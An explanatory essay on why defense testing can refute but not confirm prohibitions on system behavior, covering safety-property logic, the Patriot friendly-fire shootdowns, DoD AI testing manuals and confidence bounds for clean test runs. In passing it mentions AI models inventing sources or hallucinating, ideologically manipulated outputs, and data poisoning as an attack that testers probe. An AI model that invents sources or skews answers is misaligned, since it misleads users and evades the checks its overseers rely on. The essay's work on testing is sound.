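# Verifying prohibitions on system behavior in defense testing

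## What is a prohibition, and why can a test refute it but not confirm it?

In defense acquisition, engineers and military users conduct test and evaluation to find out whether a system does what the buyer ordered. AcqNotes' *Test and Evaluation Overview*, a reference page for US acquisition staff, defines it as comparing a system or its components "against requirements and specifications through testing". A requirement is a statement in a specification or contract of what the system shall do or be, and the buyer uses it to decide whether to accept the system. NASA's *How to Write a Good Requirement*, a checklist for engineers, reserves "shall" for requirements and uses "will" for facts and "should" for goals. Most requirements call for something to happen, for example that a radio shall reach a receiver 30 kilometers away. A prohibition is a requirement that the system shall not do something,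 for example that the same radio shall not transmit while its operator has set it to silent.

Verification means producing evidence that a system meets a stated requirement. Engineers usually choose among four methods: inspection (looking at the item or measuring it), analysis (calculating or modeling what it will do), demonstration (operating it to see whether it works) and test (operating it under controlled conditions and recording measurements). NASA's *Requirements Verification Matrix* template lists each "shall" statement with an identifier, its source and a planned verification method. "Shall not" statements are listed the same way, so each of them needs a method too.

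Defense programs test in two broad settings. Developmental testing takes place while engineers are still building the system, to find faults and check technical specifications. Operational testing puts the system in front of typical users in realistic conditions, to judge whether it works for its mission. The US statutory definition, which AcqNotes' *Operational Test and Evaluation (OT&E)* reproduces, describes a field test "under realistic combat conditions" of equipment meant for "typical military users". The US Department of Defense (DoD) instruction *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) specifies trained operators, a system representative of what the factory will deliver, and scenarios that testers derive from the system's missions. Test planners also have to start early enough to help make the program's requirements "measurable and testable", which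 is difficult for prohibitions.

### Confirming and refuting

The difficulty is one of logic before it is one of money or time. Let C be the set of all conditions the system may meet, and let X(c) mean that the system does X in condition c. In the weakest sense of "can", the claim that the system can do X is

∃c ∈ C: X(c)

or, in words, there is at least one condition in which it does X. The claim that it never does X is

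∀c ∈ C: ¬X(c)

or, in every condition, it does not do X. "Never does X" is the exact negation of "can do X", so whatever proves one refutes the other. A tester who hears the radio at 30 kilometers once has proved that it can reach that far. A tester who catches it transmitting on silent once has refuted the prohibition. But a tester who runs it on silent in n different conditions and hears nothing has established only ¬X(c₁), ¬X(c₂) and so on up to ¬X(cₙ), and nothing follows by logic about the conditions left out. More clean runs make the list longer. Unless the list comes to cover all of C, they do not turn it into a proof, though they can support a claim that violations are rare, which is a matter for statistics.

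Buyers seldom settle for a single success either. The International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE) *Guide to Writing Requirements* (2023) warns against the phrase "be able to" because the maker of a system that works once in 100 tries could argue that it is "able to" do the job. So a sensible capability requirement states the conditions and how often the system has to succeed in them, which is more than a claim that something happens at least once.

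Computer scientists encountered the same asymmetry early. Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, observed that tests can reveal that a program has bugs but can never establish that it has none. His example was a piece of hardware at his university that multiplied two 27-bit integers. Someone could in principle test all 2⁵⁴ (about 1.8 × 10¹⁶) possible multiplications, but at some tens of microseconds each, that would have taken more than 10,000 years. A machine doing a billion multiplications a second would now finish in about seven months, but at the same speed it would need roughly 10²² years to test every multiplication of two 64-bit numbers, the size ordinary processors handle today.

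Dijkstra drew a second point from his figure, which explains why anyone asks for "never". Over its whole life, the multiplier will perform a negligible share of the multiplications it could perform. The user needs only those to be correct, but nobody knows beforehand which ones they will be, so the user has to demand that all of them be correct. Similarly, the buyer of a weapon or a radio doesn't know which conditions it will meet in the field, so the buyer has to demand that a prohibition hold in all of them.

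All this applies when the tester treats the mechanism as a black box, feeding in inputs and checking outputs. Dijkstra's remedy, described in the companion text *On the reliability of programs*, was to study the internal structure until one can argue that if certain cases work, all the others must work as well. A newsletter essay, *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, collects other exceptions to his slogan. A tester can run every input if there are few enough. Otherwise, the tester can still vouch for the inputs actually tried, or can prove that all the inputs in some class behave alike and then test one from each class. The proof then extends each test's result to the rest of its class.

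The essay also acknowledges the limits of proof. A proof shows that a program conforms to its specification, but the specification may be wrong or may rest on an assumption that fails in practice, such as that no other program is writing to the same file. Proof also takes far more effort than testing, and an unfinished proof is worth little, whereas even a small amount of testing may reveal a real bug. The same is true of prohibitions, where a single violation found on the first afternoon of testing gives a defense program certain and useful information for very little effort.

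### Safety properties

A prohibition is a safety property, the term Lamport (1977) used in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* for a statement that "something will not happen". He called a statement that something must happen a liveness property. A safety property need not involve danger. For example, the rule that a server shall handle requests in order of arrival is a safety property because it forbids serving a request out of turn.

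Lamport was concerned with programs in which several processes run at once. Their steps can interleave in so many ways that he considered exhaustive testing impossible, and he proved safety properties by means of an invariant instead, a statement that stays true throughout the program's execution. One of his examples has a producer putting messages into a buffer that holds at most b of them, and a consumer taking messages out. The producer must never add to a full buffer and the consumer must never take from an empty one. If n is the number of messages in the buffer, the prohibition amounts to

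0 ≤ n ≤ b

at every moment. In outline, Lamport shows that the program starts in a permitted state, and that from any permitted state a single step of either process leads only to another permitted state. The prohibition then holds for runs of any length, in any interleaving, without anyone having to run the program. This is what confirming a "never" looks like. It depends on having a design small and explicit enough to check step by step.

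The formal definition came later, from Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*. They treat a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, σ, and a property P as the set of runs that comply with it. Write σᵢ for the first i states of a run and β for any possible continuation. P is a safety property if and only if

∀σ: σ ∉ P ⇒ ∃i ∀β: σᵢβ ∉ P

That is, whenever a run breaks the rule, there is some finite point by which it has broken it, and nothing that happens afterwards can bring the run back into compliance. If the radio transmits on silent at 14:02, the run has failed at 14:02, however quiet the radio stays until midnight. (Someone may of course repair the damage. The record of the run still contains the violation.)

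By contrast, no finite test can refute a liveness property, such as "the system shall eventually acknowledge every message". However long the test runs without an acknowledgement, one may still come. Engineers solve this by setting a deadline. "Shall acknowledge every message within two seconds" is a safety property, because once two seconds pass without an acknowledgement, the run has failed for good. Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property in their sense combines a safety property and a liveness property, so a requirement that mixes the two can be split.

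A test can refute a prohibition of this form in finite time, provided that the violation occurs during the test and somebody can recognize it. Recognition is assumed in the mathematics, which deals with complete program states. A tester on a range has only instruments and outputs, and so needs a test oracle, which is a way to decide whether an observed output is a violation. For the silent radio, a receiver tuned to the right band is enough. For an AI system that shall not deceive its user, the output alone may not be enough, because deception depends on what the system itself represents as false.

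### The rule against "not"

Authorities on requirements usually address this problem with advice about wording. Under NASA's checklist, a good requirement is stated positively and avoids "shall not". INCOSE's Rule R16 is to avoid the word "not", on the grounds that it implies "not ever", which nobody can verify in a finite time. The list of things a system should not do is also endless, so writers should describe what it should do instead.

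INCOSE rejects "The system shall not fail" and suggests requiring an availability of at least 95%, or a stated mean time between failures. It also rejects "shall not contain mercury", because proving the total absence of mercury would take an infinitely precise measurement, and suggests limiting exposure to 0.025 milligrams per cubic meter over eight hours. Neither rewrite means the same as the original. A system required to have 95% availability can be out of service for one hour in every twenty and still pass. In both cases, INCOSE replaces an open-ended prohibition, which covers every condition the system may meet and tolerates no violations, with a bounded one, which has a stated limit, set of conditions or tolerated rate, so that a finite check can determine whether the system complies. That tradeoff is reasonable for breakdowns, but it would make little sense for "shall not fire without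 a command", because no buyer would accept one unwanted shot in twenty.

When a requirement tolerates some rate of failure, a single failure no longer refutes it, because the requirement limits how often failures occur over many hours or runs. A test can then settle whether the system meets the requirement only to a stated level of confidence.

INCOSE makes an exception for a "not" that someone can verify unambiguously. For example, "shall not be red" is acceptable if the writer specifies which shades count as red. The exception shows that the word itself isn't the problem. "Shall not exceed 100 kg" is a prohibition, and an inspector with a scale can quickly settle it for a given item. "Shall detect every target" contains no "not", yet it means the same as "shall never miss a target" and covers every target, distance, background and kind of weather. INCOSE in effect concedes this in Rule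 R26, where it raises the same objection to "all", "every", "always" and "never". Even safety properties do not need a negative, and Lamport has since described them as asserting what a program is allowed to do. Changing "shall not arm before launch" to "shall remain unarmed until launch" follows the advice on wording but doesn't change what a tester has to check.

It matters how wide a range of conditions the requirement covers, whether it tolerates some rate of violation, and whether a tester can recognize a violation.

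| Requirement | Conditions covered | Tolerated rate | How a tester would find a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shall not exceed 100 kg | The item as delivered | None | Weigh it |
| Shall have at least 95% availability | A stated period of use | 5% of the time | Log the hours out of service |
| Shall detect every target | Every target in every setting | None | Compare detections with known target positions |
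| Shall not present an invented source as real | Every prompt and document | None | Look up each source |

The requirements on weight and on invented sources are both prohibitions, and neither allows exceptions. The inspector checking weight has only one condition to check. Someone looking up sources can easily catch a violation, at least where the source is public, but cannot check every possible prompt.

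### Counting the conditions

The time needed to test every condition depends on the system, and the differences are larger than intuition suggests. Suppose a control panel has ten on/off switches, and its output depends only on their current positions. A technician who spends a minute on each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 settings can try them all in about 17 hours. If a forbidden output never appears, the prohibition is proved, because no untested condition remains. Now suppose the only change is that the panel has a memory, which the technician can't see, and its output depends on the order in which the operator made the last ten switch movements. Each movement could involve any of the ten switches, so there are 10¹⁰ sequences, and testing them all at the same rate would take about 19,000 years.

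A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of different prompts exactly 1,000 tokens long is

50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁶⁹⁹

A test campaign of a billion prompts would try about one in 10⁴⁶⁹⁰ of the possible prompts. Nearly all possible prompts are gibberish that no user would type, but even if only ten tokens could sensibly come next at each position, 10¹⁰⁰⁰ prompts would remain. Many deployed models also choose their output partly at random, so a model that obeys a prohibition once may violate it the next time it gets the same prompt.

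Having too many cases to test does not by itself make a prohibition impossible to confirm. A 64-bit multiplier has far too many inputs to test exhaustively, and Lamport's producer and consumer can run forever. For the buffer they share, a short argument from the design still covers every case, because each step of the program is explicit and the forbidden state is described exactly. Confirming an open-ended prohibition on a language model also requires an argument that covers every case, which ten thousand more clean prompts will not provide.

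## Why is defense testing built to show what a system can do?

Suppose commanders at a forward base report that small drones keep getting past their defenses. A few years later, a contractor delivers a radar-guided gun with software that picks out drones. Its specification requires it to identify a small drone at three kilometers in at least 90% of approaches, and prohibits it from firing on friendly aircraft. Both statements go through the same offices, documents and test range. Even if everyone involved is careful, the final report can contain far better evidence for the 90% requirement than for the prohibition.

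### From a need to a specification

A military need is something that forces have to do but can't. For more than two decades, the Pentagon stated such needs through its Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System. A new joint requirements process replaced that system on January 15, 2026, according to the *Policies and Guides Change Log* maintained by DAU, the Pentagon's school for acquisition staff. AFACPO, a website about defense acquisition, says the new process focuses on joint operational problems, force design, integrating capabilities and the needs of combatant commands, which are the headquarters in charge of operations.

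Needs of this kind still start from a mission. The commanders in the example want the drones stopped. They don't ask for a gun that spares helicopters, because the base has no gun yet that could hit one. A rule against shooting helicopters comes up only once somebody proposes a gun, and by then the mission already defines success.

The program office then turns the need into numbers. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a chapter of a study for the Department of the Air Force (DAF), describes the master plan in which the office sets thresholds, objectives and evaluation criteria. A threshold is the lowest value the buyer will accept, and an objective is the value the buyer hopes for. This format suits drone identification, which could have a threshold of 90% and perhaps an objective of 97%. For the prohibition, the threshold and the objective are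 both zero shots at friendly aircraft. The office could set a tolerated rate instead, but an official would then have to approve in writing how often the gun may shoot at friendly aircraft.

Contractors also have a financial reason to show what a system can do. In *Correlation of Types of Requirements to Verification Methods*, a talk to the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA), Bail (2008) advised engineers to have some way of convincing the customer, "especially if you want to get paid". The contractor can stage a demonstration of the gun identifying drones, and the customer can sign for it the same day. No comparable demonstration can show that the gun will never shoot at friendly aircraft. A contractor who searches hard for such a shot earns little for finding none, and finding one may lead to a redesign and a late payment.

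Testers could push for better requirements if they were involved early enough. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, has recommended that Pentagon policy require testers to take part in acquisition strategies.

### Matching requirements to methods

Before testing begins, engineers enter a verification method for each requirement in the verification matrix. In a talk on this step, Bail, an engineer at the MITRE Corporation, called a requirement verifiable if someone can construct a valid argument, with enough objective evidence, that the finished system satisfies it. He also cited an engineering standard's stricter definition, which requires a "cost-effective finite process" to show that engineers have implemented each requirement. An open-ended prohibition can meet Bail's definition because the argument may come from the design, but it can't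 meet the standard's definition if testing is the only process available.

Bail distinguished six methods. In definitive testing, engineers compare a measured result directly with the requirement to decide whether it passes. In analytic testing, the results support an argument but are not conclusive. The other four are demonstration, inspection, analysis of the product and analysis of the process the developer used to build it. His table marks which methods suit each type of requirement. The version below gives the number he marked for each type, with examples and comments from elsewhere in the talk.

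| Type of requirement | Example | Methods marked, of six | How conclusive the evidence can be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | A given input produces a given output | 4 | Potentially measurable by testing |
| Interface | Connections to users and other systems | 2 | Potentially measurable by testing |
| Temporal | Delay before a function completes | 4 | Potentially measurable by testing |
| Capacity | 25 simultaneous users | 4 | Potentially measurable by testing |
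| Resource utilization | Limits on memory use | 4 | Potentially measurable by testing |
| Trustworthiness | Reliability, safety, protection of information | 4 | Engineers can infer it but can't definitively prove it |
| Usability | Ease of learning | 2 | No direct verification; often needs observation over time |
| Quality of construction | Ease of moving software to another computer | 3 | No definitive verification |
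| Product constraint | No operating calls outside a standard interface | 1 | An inspector can check the product |
| Process constraint | Restrictions on how developers build the product | 2 | Reviewers can check the developer's work |

The table has no row for prohibitions. A rule that software shall make no operating calls outside a standard interface is a product constraint, and an inspector can verify it by examining the code. The rule against the gun firing on friendly aircraft belongs under trustworthiness, which includes safety. Bail defined safety as features that protect against actions that could harm people or property, and a contractor can demonstrate a feature. For example, a circuit might block the gun whenever an aircraft's transponder gives the friendly reply. A tester could demonstrate that circuit in an afternoon, but the test wouldn't show what the gun does when a friendly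 aircraft's transponder has failed.

Bail similarly rewrote a vague requirement that a system "shall incorporate anti-tamper features" to say that the system must detect, resist and log all attempts to change its code. Testers can then alter the code and check whether the system detects the change. But the requirement still covers "all attempts", and testers will try only the ones they can think of.

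His plainest statement about the limits of testing concerned a requirement that a system run for 60 days on average between failures. He wrote that a test "can suggest failure to comply but not compliance". That requirement isn't a prohibition, because it allows a failure every couple of months, and a bad result may be bad luck. For an open-ended prohibition, a failed test is conclusive, but a passed test still can't suggest compliance.

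Bail proposed combining methods to verify reliability. Analytic testing would measure how often the system fails, inspection would confirm that it has built-in fault tolerance, and analysis would trace how parts might fail and with what effects. The customer would agree to the operational scenarios, and the engineers would define how to predict reliability from the results, including the confidence level. This takes more work than writing "test" in the matrix next to "shall not fire on friendly aircraft". An engineer who writes only that has planned a way to find violations of the prohibition, but no way to verify that the system obeys it.

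### Sixty approaches

Testers next plan the test event, basing its scenarios on the missions the buyer intends. The National Academies describe an Air Force tradition of testing capabilities against functional requirements under the conditions the service expects. For the gun, that means drones approaching along likely routes, by day and night and in different weather. Safety officers are unlikely to let a crewed helicopter fly in front of a loaded gun, so friendly aircraft would appear at a distance, with the gun disarmed, or as simulated tracks.

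The number of runs also depends on the question that the planners ask. Suppose they schedule 60 approaches and fail the gun if it misses 10 or more drones. With M as the number of misses,

P(M ≥ 10 | true miss rate 10%) ≈ 0.07

P(M ≥ 10 | true miss rate 20%) ≈ 0.79

So a gun that identifies 90% of drones has a 7% chance of failing the test through bad luck, and one that identifies only 80% has a 79% chance of failing, as it should. Many planners would accept those odds.

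Now suppose the same gun would fire on a friendly aircraft once in every 1,000 encounters and that, generously, each of the 60 runs includes one such encounter. The chance of seeing at least one shot at a friendly aircraft is

1 − 0.999⁶⁰ ≈ 0.06

About 94 in 100 such tests would show nothing wrong. At a base with ten friendly flights a day, the gun would then fire on one of them about every 100 days. The planners' arithmetic was correct, but they chose only enough runs to tell a miss rate of 20% from one of 10%. That is far too few runs to detect an event a hundred times rarer than the misses they were willing to accept.

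### The verdict

In US practice, evaluators report after the event on whether users can accomplish the mission with the system (operational effectiveness) and keep it working in the field (suitability). Where relevant, they also assess survivability and lethality. The National Academies call operational testing "a mission capability assessment". The last milestone they describe, full operational capability, requires a system to show that it can perform all its intended missions and functions. They list no corresponding milestone for showing that a system won't do something.

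If the gun fired on a friendly track during the test, the evaluators would presumably report it. They would then have to weigh that shot against perhaps 56 correctly identified drones when judging whether the gun does its job.

The Pentagon has also cut back the office that oversees these reports. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Military Times, 2026) reports that the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation lost about 74% of its staff and nearly 80% of its budget after a memo from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. The office has since put its annual reports, which were once public, behind a department login. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) cites a GAO finding that weapons now reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls" in effectiveness, suitability and survivability. The office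 exists to assess those qualities, and if it lacks the staff to document them, it is unlikely to have the staff to look for rare forbidden behavior.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Army's Patriot is a highly automated air defense system, and during the invasion of Iraq its batteries twice shot down friendly aircraft. In late March 2003, a battery destroyed a British Tornado near the border between Iraq and Kuwait, killing two crew members. On April 2, two US Navy F/A-18s were near Karbala, returning to their carrier, when a battery mistook one of them for an Iraqi missile and shot it down. According to a US Central Command summary, which the AI Incident Database relays from a press report, the battery notified air defense headquarters, which also designated the jet's path as a missile track. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that the two shootdowns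 killed three aircrew. In a third incident, a Patriot system wrongly tracked another US fighter, and the pilot responded by bombing a radar.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the secretary of defense, examined Patriot's performance and published a summary of its classified report. MIT Technology Review quotes the panel as calling Patriot a "substantial success", and the batteries appear to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. That verdict is reasonable for the mission, but a prohibition on engaging friendly aircraft failed the first time Patriot shot one down, regardless of how many missiles it intercepted.

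The panel blamed the general difficulty of tracking a single incoming missile among hundreds of friendly aircraft. SpaceNews reported more specific causes, including too much autonomy for the system, poor performance by the equipment that identifies friendly aircraft, and a failure to combine data from Patriot's radar with data from other sensors. Hawley's *Patriot Wars*, a study by an Army engineering psychologist with extensive experience of the system, attributes the shootdowns to a complex mix of human and machine failures. *Machine Failing* (2024) examines how earlier flaws in acquisition and software development contribute to military accidents, and the Patriot shootdowns are one of its four cases. In all of these accounts, the forbidden engagement came from a combination of radar, software, operators and headquarters, so a test of one component alone might have found no problem.

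The weakness was apparently already known. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, a blog post about the panel's report, quotes the finding that the problem was "not exactly a surprise". The panel was "puzzled" that the deficiency never attracted enough support for a robust fix. The shootdowns therefore did not result only from a failure to look for the problem, and more testing does little good if known deficiencies are not fixed.

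Air defense also shows how a positive requirement can work against a prohibition. A crew can avoid hitting friendly aircraft by never firing, but then it defends nobody. If it fires at everything resembling a missile, it will intercept more missiles but also hit more friendly aircraft. If testers score only interceptions, software that is quick to label a track a missile will tend to outscore software that is slower to do so.

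### What the rules require for AI

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out how operational and live-fire testers should evaluate AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Testers still judge effectiveness, suitability, survivability and lethality, but they must also look for unintended behavior. They have to measure how often the system does its assigned tasks correctly and "how often the system performed unintended tasks", evaluate the consequences of potential errors, and characterize emergent behavior, which is unexpected, unprogrammed behavior that arises from interactions within the system.

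Counting unintended tasks and characterizing emergent behavior both add to testing, but neither verifies a prohibition. Counting produces a rate, which a program could compare with a tolerated rate if its requirements set one, but the manual doesn't supply one. Characterizing emergent behavior produces a description of what the testers saw.

Test strategies must also include precision and recall, two standard measures for software that classifies things. For software that recognizes missiles, recall is the share of real missiles that it labels as missiles. Precision is the share of its "missile" labels that are correct, so it falls whenever the software mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile. Suppose the software recognizes 95% of missiles and mislabels 1% of friendly aircraft. In a test with 100 missiles and 100 aircraft, it labels 95 missiles correctly and one aircraft wrongly:

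precision = 95 / (95 + 1) ≈ 99%

In a campaign with 20 missiles and 20,000 friendly flights, the same software labels 19 missiles correctly and 200 aircraft wrongly:

precision = 19 / (19 + 200) ≈ 9%

The software is unchanged, but the system has a different operational profile, which is the mix of situations it meets in use and how often each occurs. The manual partly addresses this problem. Under it, testers should hold back independent data that represent operational use, and may measure how closely their data match the real environment. The independent data must include examples unlike the developers' training data. But the scenarios should come from existing material, such as defense planning scenarios, so the result depends on how well planners predicted the mix of situations.

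The manual's scope is a bigger limitation. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labeled examples. It does not apply to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, or to generative AI, which includes the language models behind chatbots. The department planned to update the manual once test procedures for such systems matured. The Trump administration has since renamed the department, and on the Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications*, a list with entries as recent as July 2026, the manual still has its original date of December 9, 2024 and no recorded change. (Guidebooks from early 2025 offer methods for developmental testing.)

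Despite this exclusion, the manual's glossary defines hallucination, a form of fabrication, as generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source. Test plans must account for hallucinations as one of the things that may push a system outside its expected limits. But none of the manual's procedures apply to language models.

*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Claude, Anthropic's language model, through a targeting platform called Maven Smart System to help generate and prioritize about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran.

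Even when official principles address unwanted behavior, they may never become requirements, which leaves testers with no stated requirement to verify. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a GAO survey of officials on ten military AI projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Four said their project's requirements didn't align with the Pentagon's 2021 Responsible AI tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Some projects were at an early stage, so the answers may improve. *Safe and Effective* (2025), a report from the think tank CNAS, had urged the Pentagon to translate such principles into performance parameters that testers can assess.

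### Thirty days and a benchmark

In January 2026, the Department of War (2026) issued an AI strategy that leaves less time for testing. It calls for giving military users the latest AI models within 30 days of public release, and makes this a primary purchasing criterion. The strategy lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" that officials must eliminate, and creates a board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Hegseth as saying that the department now treats barriers such as test and evaluation as "operational risks".

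The board can't waive legal requirements set by Congress, which include operational and live-fire testing of major weapon programs. But many detailed procedures, such as those for counting unintended tasks, come from the department's own manuals.

The strategy also states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here presumably means how well a model's behavior matches what people want from it. The department has thus decided to tolerate some unwanted behavior, without stating which behavior or how much. It measures success by deployment speed, usage and mission effect, and future funding will depend mainly on the last two. A model that occasionally invents a source could score well on all three measures if nobody notices.

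Kane and Chaudhry agree that many of the old barriers had to go, but object that the Pentagon hasn't built the capacity to evaluate what it adopts. They note that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 made assurance one of its four pillars but neither named an office to provide it nor directed funding to it. They also argue that haste may be self-defeating, because operators learn to distrust and bypass a model if nobody has identified how it fails.

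The Pentagon has taken a step toward that capacity. In March 2026, its Defense Innovation Unit, working with the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, sought proposals for an evaluation harness, which is software that runs AI models through tests and scores the results. The defense journalist Michael Peck reported that the harness should continuously assess new models against "mission-specific benchmarks". According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals*, vendors should build those benchmarks by identifying the capabilities a mission needs, breaking them into measurable tasks, creating realistic scenarios and defining scoring criteria. This method covers a prohibition only if someone turns it into a task. To test a ban on making up answers, for example, an evaluator could ask the model a question its files don't answer and score whether it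 admits that the answer isn't there.

Besides running mission tasks, the harness should execute adversarial prompts automatically, audit AI agents and simulate degraded networks, all of which can expose violations. A harness that can run thousands of prompts against each new model would help testers find forbidden behavior. Officials would still have to decide whether any score short of perfect is good enough.

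The department takes a different approach to one restriction on AI behavior. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring 'Unbiased' AI* describes procurement guidance under which language models must not manipulate their responses in favor of ideological positions. Officials may ask vendors about training, evaluations and safeguards. If an output appears to break the rule, an official sends written notice and the contractor has 15 business days to respond. This process makes good use of the fact that one bad output can refute a claim of compliance. But officials learn of a violation only after it has occurred, and only if a user recognizes it.

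### The testers' reply

Testers can fairly object that they characterize risk as well as confirm performance. Under Department of Defense rules for AI, they assess risks and quantify the risks to users where possible. They also have to define the whole operational space and give a rationale for how the system performs across it. Their techniques include negative testing, which deliberately feeds a system invalid or unexpected inputs, and fuzz testing, which generates such inputs at random.

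Some branches of testing exist to find unwanted outcomes. Safety evaluators examine what could go wrong in an AI system's critical functions. In live-fire tests, engineers fire munitions at a vehicle or aircraft to learn how it might fail to protect its crew. For AI systems, these tests must include attacks such as data poisoning, in which an adversary corrupts the data a model learns from. Cyber testers look for weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, and the Department of War issued a new manual for them, *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (February 2026).

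The reply has mathematical force too. Suppose the gun's rare shots at friendly aircraft happen mostly when a transponder has failed, and that in this condition the gun fires one time in ten. A tester who suspects as much and runs 30 simulated encounters with failed transponders will see at least one shot with probability

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96

Twice as many runs under ordinary conditions had a 6% chance of finding a violation. Searching where trouble is likely finds violations far more efficiently than sampling typical missions. But the results no longer show how often violations occur in ordinary use, and the search depends on someone having suspected the transponder.

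Combinatorial testing, which the manual also lists, relies less on testers' suspicions. Testers choose a small set of runs that covers every combination of settings for every pair of inputs, or for every group of three or more if resources allow. For a panel of ten on/off switches with no memory, six runs can cover all the pairs, whereas an exhaustive test needs 1,024. If a pair of switch positions is enough to cause a forbidden output, one of the six runs will produce it, so six clean runs rule out every fault of that kind. They don't rule out a fault that requires three particular positions at once.

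The testers are right that they look for unwanted outcomes, often skillfully. Their reply is weaker on what happens afterwards. A program's managers may know about a deficiency and not fix it, as happened with Patriot. And when a search finds nothing, the buyer still has to decide how much confidence to place in that result, and the manual provides no figure for this.

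## How many clean test runs would support "never"?

Elementary statistics gives a figure for how much confidence a clean test deserves. Suppose each run has the same chance p of producing a violation, and the outcome of one run has no influence on the next. The chance that n runs all come out clean is then

(1 − p)ⁿ

If p is large, a long series of clean runs would take remarkable luck. Statisticians usually draw the line at luck of one in twenty. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper confidence bound, which is the highest violation rate still compatible with the clean result at that level of confidence:

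p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A system whose true rate is above the bound would pass such a test less than 5% of the time. The true rate may be far below the bound, or zero, and testers can't tell which from the clean runs.

| Clean runs | Violation rate still possible | Violations that rate would cause at 10,000 uses a day |
|---|---|---|
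| 60 | 4.9% | About 490 a day |
| 300 | 1% | About 100 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | About 10 a day |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | About 1 a day |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | About 1 every 100 days |

After 60 clean encounters, the anti-drone gun could still have a rate of firing on friendly aircraft of almost 5%. At a base with ten friendly flights a day, that would mean a shot at one of them about every two days.

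Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% changes the bound to about 4.6/n, so testers need about 50% more runs to support the same limit. Cutting the bound by a factor of ten takes ten times as many runs. Testers also need more runs if they observe a violation. To support a limit of 1% at 95% confidence, they need 299 runs with no violations or 473 with one. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly more cautious formula, 1 − 0.025^(1/n), because it calculates a lower and an upper bound together and splits the 5% chance of error between them. Under either formula, the bound stays above zero for any number of runs.

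### 342,000 years

For equipment that runs continuously, engineers count violations per hour. If the rate is constant, T clean hours give an upper bound on it of about 3/T. A common target for failures that could bring down an airliner is 10⁻⁹ per hour. Supporting that target by testing alone takes about 3 billion clean hours, which is about 342,000 years on one unit or 342 years on a thousand identical units running side by side.

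NASA engineers Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that statistical methods cannot establish failure probabilities of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ for missions lasting one to ten hours. Testing even the easiest combination, 10⁻⁷ for a one-hour mission, would take about 3,400 years on one unit.

Butler and Finelli also examined two apparent shortcuts. The first is reliability growth models, which fit a curve to the failures that engineers find and fix during development, then project it forward. Butler and Finelli found that these models still need excessive amounts of testing. The second is fault-tolerant software, in which separate teams write several versions of the same program so that the other versions can outvote or replace one that fails. If each of two versions fails once in 100,000 runs and their failures are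 independent, both fail together only once in 10 billion runs, and 300,000 clean runs of each version would seem to support that figure. But programmers may make the same mistake in the same difficult place, and then the versions fail together far more often. To rule that out by experiment, testers would need about 30 billion joint runs, as many as they would need without the shortcut.

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) made the same point about software in the most critical roles. Developers don't usually demonstrate rigorously that it meets its numerical targets, which are often at or beyond the limit of what anyone can achieve or, more often, demonstrate. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood described the levels that people can claim with scientific justification as "relatively modest". According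 to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its strictest safety level, while another part acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

Measurement can still be useful when the reliability requirement is less strict. For a prohibition with a tolerated rate of one in 1,000, about 3,000 clean runs would be enough, and many programs can do that many in simulation. Ashmore (2014), of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in all cases. Standards are therefore unlikely to require it, and he warned that a program that only follows the standard may miss chances to reduce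 risk.

### What the formula takes for granted

The 3/n bound depends on four assumptions: the runs match the operational profile, they are independent, the test oracle catches every violation, and the fielded system is the one testers examined. If any of them fails, the real violation rate may be well above the calculated bound.

The operational profile is often the hardest part to get right. If the gun fires on one in ten friendly aircraft with failed transponders and never on the others, its overall rate is 0.1% when 1% of encounters involve a failed transponder. If battle damage raises that share to 10%, the rate rises to 1%. If no condition is more than k times as common in the field as in the test, the field rate is at most k times the test rate, so planners can allow for error in the profile by multiplying the bound by k. This doesn't work for a condition that the testers left out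 entirely, because no value of k is large enough.

Simulator runs can easily fail to be independent. Suppose testers report 3,000 clean runs, but they ran 30 scenarios 100 times each, and the software always gives the same output for the same input. They have only 30 independent results, so the bound is 9.5% instead of 0.1%.

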